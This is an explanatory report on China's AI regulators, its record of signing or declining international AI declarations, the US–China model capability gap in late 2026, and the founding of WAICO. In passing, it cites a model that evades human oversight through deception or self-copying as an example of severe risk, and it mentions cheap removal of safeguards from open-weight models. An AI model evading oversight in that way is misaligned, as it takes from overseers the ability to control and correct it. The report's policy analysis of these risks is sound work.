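# China's role in global AI governance and the limits on Western AI firms in the Chinese market

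## Background: who decides about AI in China, and the terms used

China and the United States build the world's most capable AI models, but the leading American models are not legally on sale in mainland China. A company must register a generative AI service with the Chinese government before offering it to the public there. The main American developers also exclude Chinese customers in their terms of service, partly in response to American policy.

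Both facts are relevant to whether governments can agree to limit dangerous AI. An agreement that left out China would not cover one of the two countries where dangerous capabilities are likely to appear first, but including China would mean binding companies and regulators that do little ordinary business with each other.

China is a close second to the United States in AI. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, found that only American models led its capability index from 2023 through 2025. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and never by less than four.

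### The Chinese institutions

Several bodies share responsibility for AI policy in China. The Communist Party's leadership sets the direction, the cabinet (the State Council) and its ministries write rules to match, and standards committees supply the technical detail. Local governments often test policies before the central government adopts them nationally.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the most power over what an AI company may release. It led the binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI services, and it runs the registration procedure. It is the office of a Party commission, so its work includes policing what people read and write online. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) ranks it as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI.

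TC260, a committee under the CAC, writes cybersecurity standards and many of the standards for AI safety. Most of these are formally voluntary, but the CAC's rules give them force. For example, a developer that registers a service has to assess its safety, and a TC260 document of February 2024 set out most of what that assessment should contain. The committee works quickly. It published a general framework of AI risks in September 2024 and, four months later, a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out. Sheehan and Singer report that some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect by October 2025. The CAC guided the second version of the framework, and experts from companies including Alibaba and Huawei helped write it.

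The other bodies have narrower tasks:

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology licenses telecommunications businesses and steers industrial policy for hardware and software.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research and leads the rules on its ethical review.
- The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs export controls, including the list of technologies that Chinese companies need a licence to send abroad.
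- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs negotiates with other governments and presents China's proposals at the United Nations. Its diplomacy extends to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which began in Shanghai in July 2026.
- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates the "AI+" programme for spreading AI through the economy. Together with MOFCOM it also screens foreign investment for security risks.

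The Chinese diplomats who sign AI safety agreements with foreign governments do not regulate Chinese developers. These agreements change what developers do only once the CAC or another domestic regulator turns their promises into rules or standards.

### The developers

Three American companies compete for the lead: Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Elon Musk's xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build large models.

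The Chinese field is more crowded. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of companies with competitive models. The best known abroad are DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, and Z.ai, which makes GLM. Much larger technology companies, such as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, also maintain model families. One newcomer is the food-delivery company Meituan, which released LongCat 2.0, trained entirely on Chinese chips, in June 2026. Within weeks the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many models.

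Z.ai appears as Zhipu, its older name, in many American documents. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in Beijing in 2019, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to sell shares to the public, according to a profile by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026). American exporters need a licence to sell controlled goods to organisations on the US Entity List, which includes Z.ai.

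Any agreement would have to cover many more developers in China than in the United States, where three companies do nearly all the frontier work. The list of Chinese firms could also change within a year.

### The terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model can lose the label quickly. At its launch in July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 outranked the standard version of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena, a site where people vote on which model's answer is better. Opus 4.8 had been a frontier model only weeks earlier, as Axios noted in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

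A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3.1-Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is on the public download site Hugging Face. Most leading American models are proprietary, so customers send requests to the company's computers and never receive the weights.

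Open weights are harder to govern because a developer cannot recall a file that others have copied. A report by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), written with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, puts the cost of removing a powerful open model's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing. The report argues for action against Chinese models, and its tone reflects that, but there is independent evidence of what such models can do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to create working attacks on six releases of the browser. Openness can also be partial or temporary. The Homeland Security Committee found that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Beijing has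 also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Regulators like it because they can set a threshold, such as 10^26 operations, before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. But it is an imperfect guide to capability. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 3.5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 3, released in February 2025, and that the Chinese company Moonshot used 4.2 × 10^24 to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November. Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher on Epoch's capability index with roughly one eightieth of the compute, but a threshold of 10^26 would have covered only Grok 3.

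*Distillation* means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. This requires access to the stronger model but not to its weights. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models in September 2026, though analysts did not think distillation was the only reason the gap between Chinese and US labs had narrowed.

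"Safety" is the most troublesome of these terms. Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety (preventing accidents) and security (protection against attack or political threat). In July 2024, the Party's Central Committee resolved to create oversight systems for the *anquan* of artificial intelligence. English versions usually say "safety", which an American specialist would take to mean preventing models from deceiving their operators or helping someone build a weapon. But the official study materials classed the subject under public safety and national security, alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters, as Ng explained in *AI Policy in China*, a talk for the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

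The same word also covers political content. Sheehan and Singer judge that controlling politically sensitive material has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules, although Chinese policy documents now also discuss weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. Two governments could therefore sincerely endorse "AI safety" in a joint text but commit themselves to different things.

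### Permission, willingness and use

People who say that American AI is "banned in China" or that American firms have "left China" often mix up whether a company can legally sell there, whether it is willing to, and what people in China actually use.

The Chinese government gives permission, and the company decides, within the limits of American law, whether it is willing to offer its product in China. Either decision can change without the other. If the CAC registered Claude, Anthropic's terms would still exclude Chinese customers, and if Anthropic dropped those terms, it would still need registration before it could offer Claude to the Chinese public.

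People in China can still use American models without either. The accusations of distillation imply that some do. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest American models' outputs. Open-weight models can be used without such methods. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and a copy runs as well in China as in the United States. This evidence doesn't show how many people in China use American models, and covert use is hard to count.

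The separation is much weaker in the other direction. The committee found that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading American systems. Much of that use is difficult to trace, since a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

### The capability gap in late 2026

On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download) was about three months behind the best American model on sale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which scores models from different years on a common scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, a level that Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before. China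 leads in open-weight models, since the best American one, Amazon Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

The 93-day figure compares open-weight models with proprietary ones, so it leaves out Chinese models with private weights, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The gap between the two countries could therefore be smaller. The figure also excludes models that laboratories in either country have built but not released. The lag grows by a day for every day without a better open model. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, or 52 if measured to 23 October, when customers could first use the model through Moonshot's own service.

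The gap differs on other tests. On a different Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 at its October launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills, six to seven months behind the leading closed models. In April, CAISI (2026) had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall, but the two results do not show how fast the gap is closing because they come from different models and different tests.

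The gap between American and Chinese AI is also reported as a percentage, which is less informative than a lag in months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. On the Progress Index, Kimi's score is about 8 percent below that of Claude Fable 5.2. What a percentage point means depends on the scale used. A lag in months matters directly for policy because it is roughly how long a capability that first appears in an American product takes to reach anyone who can download a Chinese model.

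### Chronology

The dates below cover the rules, refusals, talks and model releases that recur most often in later sections.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August 2023 | China's interim rules for public generative AI services take effect. |
| 1–2 November 2023 | China and the United States both sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain. |
| 14 May 2024 | American and Chinese officials hold their first intergovernmental talks devoted to AI, in Geneva. |
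| 9 July 2024 | OpenAI starts blocking access from China to its service for software developers. |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight reasoning model. |
| September 2025 | Anthropic extends its ban to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. |
| September 2025 | TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre publish version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. |
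| July 2026 | WAICO begins in Shanghai. |
| September 2026 | US agencies accuse six Chinese companies of training on American models. |
| 4 November 2026 | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. |

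## The international AI commitments China has made and declined

China has signed several international declarations on AI, but none of them requires it to do anything specific or lets outsiders check what it does. The United States has not accepted specific obligations or outside checks on AI either.

A government can take part in this diplomacy to five increasing degrees:

1. It attends a meeting.
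2. It signs a declaration of shared aims.
3. It joins a body with continuing work, such as a scientific panel.
4. It accepts a specific duty, such as testing models before release.
5. It accepts outside checks on whether it performs that duty.

The biggest step in commitment is from stating an aim to accepting a duty. A promise creates a duty only if someone could describe an act that would break it. Governments do not always take these steps in order. For example, a country can nominate an expert to a panel without signing any declaration.

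The table covers the main declarations. REAIM, short for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, is a series of conferences on military AI.

| Text | China | United States | What a signing government took on |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | Signed | Signed | Shared aims |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Shared aims |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | Not invited | Signed | Shared aims, including a network of safety institutes |
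| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Attended, did not sign | Signed | A plan to define severe risks |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Attended, did not sign | Signed | Shared aims |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Shared aims |
| REAIM text, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Shared aims |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Shared aims and voluntary projects |
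| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | Support for mandatory testing |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Took part, did not sign | A few specific duties, under national oversight |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, to the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Wu called for AI to remain under human control and for developing countries to have more say, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union backed the resulting declaration.

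Britain was cautious about how closely to involve China. It did not list China among the "like-minded" participants in the second day's ministerial meeting, and Wu was missing from the group photograph. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Wu's ministry said afterwards that he had attended.

China's commitments at Bletchley were limited. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the participating governments resolved to identify shared risks and build "respective risk-based policies", while recognising that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and laws. They only "encourage" developers to be open about dangerous capabilities. Both China and Britain could have stopped all testing for such capabilities without breaking the declaration.

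The declaration is still useful because it names specific dangers. The governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and the problem of keeping AI aligned with human intent. Because the word *anquan* covers so much, this list leaves less room for misunderstanding than a general promise of "AI safety" would.

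China attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but the hosts invited it only to the ministers' meeting, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research organisation. Ten countries and the European Union therefore signed the leaders' Seoul Declaration without China.

China took part in the ministers' meeting in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024) also lists China among the governments present. But China is not among the 27 countries that signed the ministerial statement alongside the European Union.

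That statement went further than Bletchley. Ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), as published by the Australian government, gives examples that include a model that helps non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons and one that evades human oversight by deception or by copying itself. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France, but they called this an "ambition", so a government that produced nothing would not have broken a duty. China's reasons for not signing are unclear.

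One Chinese developer accepted more than its government did. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was among 16 companies that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* sets out what they promised:

- Each company would publish a framework for measuring severe risks before the French summit in early 2025.
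- The framework would define which risks were intolerable.
- If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model.

The first promise is specific, because anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. The last is weaker than it looks, because each company sets its own thresholds and no outside body has the power to check them. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) counts three Chinese signatories and describes similar voluntary promises that 17 firms made inside China, but neither set of promises binds the Chinese state.

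China raised its level of representation for the Paris summit of February 2025 by sending Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing as President Xi Jinping's special representative. It also signed the final statement and appears on the list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada. The United States and Britain refused to sign.

The United States and Britain refused to sign for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned at the summit that "excessive regulation" would deter innovation, DW (2025) reported. The British government complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. China's signature does not show that it would accept stricter safety rules than the Americans would, because the statement contained none. The statement called for AI to be open, ethical, safe and trustworthy, and it covered only civil uses,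 according to Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Concordia AI judged that the statement mainly promoted development and that the summit produced no concrete safety protocols.

The United States and Britain rejoined China in endorsing the declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The declaration dealt largely with spreading AI's benefits and access to the technology, and its projects were voluntary.

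### More demanding texts without either power

In September 2026, 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, signed a text that came closer to outside checks. They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene governments when models crossed capability thresholds, but did not themselves agree to submit to one. Neither China nor the United States is among the signatories listed in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

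The Paris Call, which President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026, includes some concrete commitments. Signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their model evaluations in a standard format. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and developers promised mechanisms to shut down their models, including during training and internal use.

Other parts of the declaration are softer. Developers have to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate", and national authorities would oversee compliance rather than an international inspector. The declaration sets no common limit on risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA said it "lacks teeth". Stanciuc also reported that China, the United States, Google and Meta had not signed, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took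 part in the meeting.

China appears on neither of the two lists of signatories below, which differ because the organisers kept the declaration open. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, names nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain and omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI.

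In the Canadian version, the participants named transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent. The Dutch version and the French president's version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), add verification, the part of an agreement that would require governments to accept outside checks.

No Chinese developer signed the Paris Call. This leaves a practical gap, because the signatories recognised the danger of people removing safeguards from open-weight models, and Chinese developers make the strongest of these models.

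### The United Nations

China and the United States have supported each other's AI proposals at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. In July it adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping developing countries build the skills and infrastructure to use AI. Both passed by consensus, meaning no country asked for a vote. Such resolutions are recommendations, so supporting them commits a government to little.

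In August 2025 the Assembly created two continuing bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss policy. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States against. The members, who include scientists from both countries, serve as individuals. The panel cannot inspect a laboratory or order a government to act.

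China's support for the panel counts as joining a body, which goes further than signing a declaration. It also fits China's preference for the UN as the main forum, since developing countries have more votes there than in the smaller groups of American allies. The vote shows that China will support international scientific work on AI, but it doesn't show that China would let the UN examine its models.

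On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. He said countries also needed credible ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

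The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He described a system with both duties and outside checks, but whether it would bind China would depend on its legal form. The General Assembly could endorse a framework but not make it binding. The Security Council can impose obligations, but China and the United States can each veto them. A treaty would bind only the countries that joined it.

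On 8 December, Euronews' *China says it backs global framework for AI safety* (2026) reported that Beijing supports a framework in principle. Beijing would have to decide separately whether to accept particular tests or inspectors.

### Shared evidence and the institute network

China has a modest part in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments commissioned at the Bletchley summit. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated the panel that advised on the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report lists China among the nominating countries, but not the United States. Two Tsinghua University scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, were senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was in the writing group.

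The work gives Chinese and foreign experts a shared account of the evidence but does not commit their governments to a policy. The panel provides only technical feedback, and Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations.

China does not belong to the main network of government institutes that test AI models, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The idea came from the leaders' session in Seoul, to which the hosts had not invited China. The leaders declared a "shared ambition" to build a network among "key partners". A first meeting in San Francisco was already planned for later that year, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit*. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

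China was never invited, so its absence is not a refusal. There is some evidence that it is interested. At the Paris summit in 2025, Chinese universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its founders presented it as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes and as a channel for international dialogue.

But the association's launch does not show that China would accept the network's work. Concordia AI noted that officials had not yet publicly confirmed the government backing the association claimed. Its mandate and its capacity to test models were also unclear. A better test would be to invite China on conditions, such as requiring members to share evaluation methods or jointly test one another's models. China's answer would show whether it wanted only recognition or was also ready to share technical information.

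China's exclusion limits the network whether or not China would have joined if invited. The Paris Call's signatories want the network to make test results more comparable across countries, but without a Chinese member, it has no direct way to do this for the models of one of the two leading AI powers.

### Military AI and autonomous weapons

China has become more reluctant to sign texts on military AI. In 2023, China and the United States both signed the first REAIM Call to Action at The Hague, a general appeal for responsible use. In 2024, China declined to sign the more detailed Blueprint for Action in Seoul. India and Israel also attended without signing. The blueprint covered compliance with international law, human oversight and risk assessment, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024). The foundation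 thought China's reasons were probably strategic.

China's refusal to endorse the blueprint does not mean it rejected everything in it. The blueprint stressed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and two months later Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. China may have objected to another part of the blueprint, or preferred to make the point directly with the United States.

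The American position has also changed. At the third REAIM conference, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and neither China nor the United States was among them.

On autonomous weapons, China's position sounds stricter than it is. In 2018 it told UN talks in Geneva that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on their development. But a paper it submitted that year defined such weapons by five features:

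- The weapon is lethal.
- It operates without human intervention or control for its entire mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and injures regardless of the circumstances or the target.
- It can learn by itself and expand its abilities beyond what humans expect.

Very few real weapons would meet all five conditions. A drone that searches an area, selects vehicles and attacks them without human approval would fall outside the definition if its operator could recall it, or if it attacked only tanks. Armies have good reasons to want both features, so a ban on these terms would mainly prohibit weapons that no commander would want.

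In 2022 China proposed dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones to be banned and "acceptable" ones to be regulated. The unacceptable group kept essentially the same narrow definition. China abstained in December 2023 when the General Assembly voted 152 to 4 for a resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons. Guterres repeated in November 2026 that states should urgently begin negotiating a binding treaty. China's support for such a treaty would mean little until negotiators agreed on which weapons the treaty covered.

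### Willingness to be bound

China tends to sign broad declarations that are open to most countries and to stay out of more specific ones drafted by smaller groups. It may be avoiding specific duties, or it may be avoiding texts written mainly by American allies. The signatures alone do not show which explanation is right, because the more specific texts have usually come from those allies.

The Seoul ministerial statement and the REAIM blueprint are the best evidence that China is reluctant to accept demanding commitments, since Chinese officials were present and could have signed. But American allies hosted both meetings, which might also explain why China declined. A demanding text negotiated at the UN, or proposed by China itself, would be a better test of the two explanations.

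The United States refused the 2025 Paris statement, voted against the members of the UN panel and did not sign the Paris Call. If missing signatures prove that China would reject a binding agreement, they prove the same about the United States. Either government might refuse a weak declaration but accept a strict agreement that bound its rival.

China accepts intrusive checks in at least one other field. As a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, it lets international inspectors visit its chemical plants. This shows that China does not object to all inspections, but it is limited evidence about AI, because chemical plants do not give China a strategic advantage that inspectors might expose. China's response to the oversight terms of the framework Guterres wants would be much stronger evidence than its signature on a declaration that imposes no duties.

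## China's own proposals and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The texts China drafts itself are better evidence of what it wants than the ones it signs or refuses to sign, because American allies did not choose the wording. The main ones are a 2023 statement of principles, a 2025 action plan and the 2026 agreement that founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). All three focus more on spreading AI than on restraining it.

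The term "AI governance" covers two aims. *Governance as development and access* means helping countries obtain AI, train people to use it and gain a say in the rules. *Governance as limits on dangerous systems* means deciding what developers may not build or release, and checking that they comply. A government can want both, and the two partly overlap, since a country without trained engineers cannot test a model. But the first mainly requires teachers, money and suppliers, while the second requires thresholds, inspectors and consequences for breaking the rules.

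### The Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023

Xi announced the initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. He was speaking at a forum of countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad. The text is a short list of principles for all countries, and no government had to sign it.

China proposed that anyone who supplies AI to another country should obey that country's laws, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another state's internal affairs. This sovereignty principle would help a small country when a foreign company ignores its privacy law. It would also support China's demand that foreign chatbots follow Chinese censorship rules. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a briefing from SESEC, the office that represents European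 standards bodies in China, identifies sovereignty as one of two principles in the initiative that laid the groundwork for WAICO. The other is that countries should develop AI as a global public good, within the UN framework, to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries.

China was more pointed about access to technology. It said every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, called for open-source sharing, and opposed exclusive groups and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain. The initiative did not name the United States, which had tightened its export controls on advanced chips the day before. The passage on sharing made no exception for technology that is dangerous to share.

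China wanted a system for testing and assessing AI based on levels of risk. It also wanted developers to keep AI under human control and make it possible for others to review and trace what their systems do. India's World, a foreign-policy magazine, describes the initiative as an argument for balancing innovation with safety. The safety provisions are hard to apply because the text does not define the risk levels, name a tester or set out what happens to a model that fails. It would therefore be difficult to show that any government had broken them.

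China proposed that countries develop AI norms and standards by broad consensus while respecting differences in national policy. It also supported discussions at the UN about an international institution for AI.

### The Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025

China released the action plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. The *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (full text in Xinhua, 2025) describes AI as a possible "international public good" that also brings unprecedented risks. One of its 13 articles is mainly about safety, while most concern either what an AI industry needs, such as data centres, electricity, datasets and open-source software, or ways for governments and businesses to use AI.

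The plan includes respect for sovereignty among its principles, but without the detail given in 2023. Its proposals on access are more practical than before. Countries would help one another build networks and computing centres, particularly in the developing world, and open-source communities would work across borders.

The safety article goes further than the initiative. Under it, countries would assess risks promptly, manage AI by category and level of risk, build a system for testing it and share information about threats. They would also spend more on research to make models safer and easier to interpret.

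For standards, China pointed to existing bodies: the International Telecommunication Union, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. American and European experts work in all three, so the plan did not propose a separate Chinese system.

The most promising idea for safety in the initiative and the plan is shared platforms for countries to recognise one another's safety assessments. The article on helping developing countries lists these alongside joint laboratories and training. Nothing else in either document is as close to practical cooperation on dangerous models. Under mutual recognition, a country accepts another country's test results instead of repeating the test, so the two must first agree on what counts as a good test.

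But the plan sets no deadline, defines no level of danger at which a developer must stop, and gives outsiders no right to inspect a model. A government could therefore endorse all 13 articles without placing any new restrictions on its developers.

### WAICO's members

Premier Li Qiang proposed the new organisation on the day the plan came out, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that Ma Zhaoxu, a senior diplomat, said at the time that the organisation would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join.

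Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and António Guterres attended, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries signed at the end of July. Ministers from Brunei and Togo travelled to China to sign, while Iran and Sudan sent their ambassadors, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The table follows SESEC's list, which places Russia in Asia.

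| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed at the end of July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
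| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

WAICO had 38 founding members by 9 November. The Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun gave that figure without naming the newest member, according to the Xinhua reporters 曹 and 孙 (2026) in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. Guo also said that China was the first country to ratify the agreement, or formally consent to be bound by it. China's legislature had voted to ratify it three days earlier, Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported. Guo promised to work towards getting the organisation running, so WAICO was not yet fully operating in November.

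A Chinese research centre, quoted by SESEC, estimates that the 37 countries in the table have nearly half of the world's land and people. China's 1.4 billion people are a large part of that population. The members' share of the AI industry is much smaller. The table does not include any EU country, the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India, Israel or Singapore. China is the only member whose companies build models near the frontier.

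SESEC reports that any state can join WAICO, so the governments that haven't joined probably chose not to. By contrast, the international network of testing institutes never invited China.

India's absence is the most awkward for a body that claims to serve the Global South. Ludovika, a site run by Hungary's University of Public Service, notes that Brazil, Russia and South Africa joined, and attributes India's absence partly to Pakistan. Pakistan cannot be the whole reason, because India already belongs to a regional security group, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, with both Pakistan and China.

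### Its organs and powers

WAICO has a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council may set up working groups and other subsidiary bodies. It may also grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation, which would let the United States follow the work without joining. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, devoted part of a podcast to whether China and the United States could cooperate through WAICO. After the signing, SESEC reported that the organisation was still settling its leadership.

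The official accounts describe no safety duties, inspections or penalties. Xinhua reporters 孙 and 周 (2026) write in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* that the agreement covers the organisation's purpose, principles, functions, structure, decision procedures and membership. They add that membership will not affect cooperation with other countries or put "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" on a member's AI development. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for some constraints, but a government planning to inspect laboratories would be unlikely to recruit members with that assurance.

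*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists promoting safe, ethical and trustworthy AI among the organization's aims, after wider international cooperation and better access to the technology. The table below sorts the agreement's main provisions and the three work priorities by the aim they serve.

| Provision | Content | Aim it serves |
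|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Beneficial, safe and fair AI for all humanity | Both, in general terms |
| Principles | The UN Charter and respect for national sovereignty | Neither directly, though sovereignty is a ready argument against inspections |
| First priority | Training, joint research, policy exchange and technical cooperation | Development and access |
| Second priority | Matching countries that need AI with suppliers, industrial cooperation and shared open-source projects | Development and access |
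| Third priority | Support for the UN, its development goals and its 2024 agreement on digital policy | Mainly development and access |
| Observers | A seat for non-members and other organisations | Either |
| Working groups | New bodies on subjects the Council chooses | Either |

WAICO therefore mainly serves development and access. The Council could create a working group on testing dangerous models, but none of the three priorities requires safety work.

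The priorities also differ from what China had suggested a year before. They include matching suppliers with buyers, which the action plan had proposed doing through events, but not the platforms for recognising safety assessments. Ma had expected the organisation to start with guidelines, but it will start with training and technology. One likely reason is that governments will join more readily for benefits than for rules they have not seen.

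Another reason may be that limits on frontier models would affect almost no WAICO member except China. Kenya or Laos could accept a strict testing rule without giving anything up, because neither has a frontier developer. China would be restricting its own companies but not their American competitors. Even if the Chinese government favoured such limits, WAICO would be a poor place to negotiate them because the United States is not a member.

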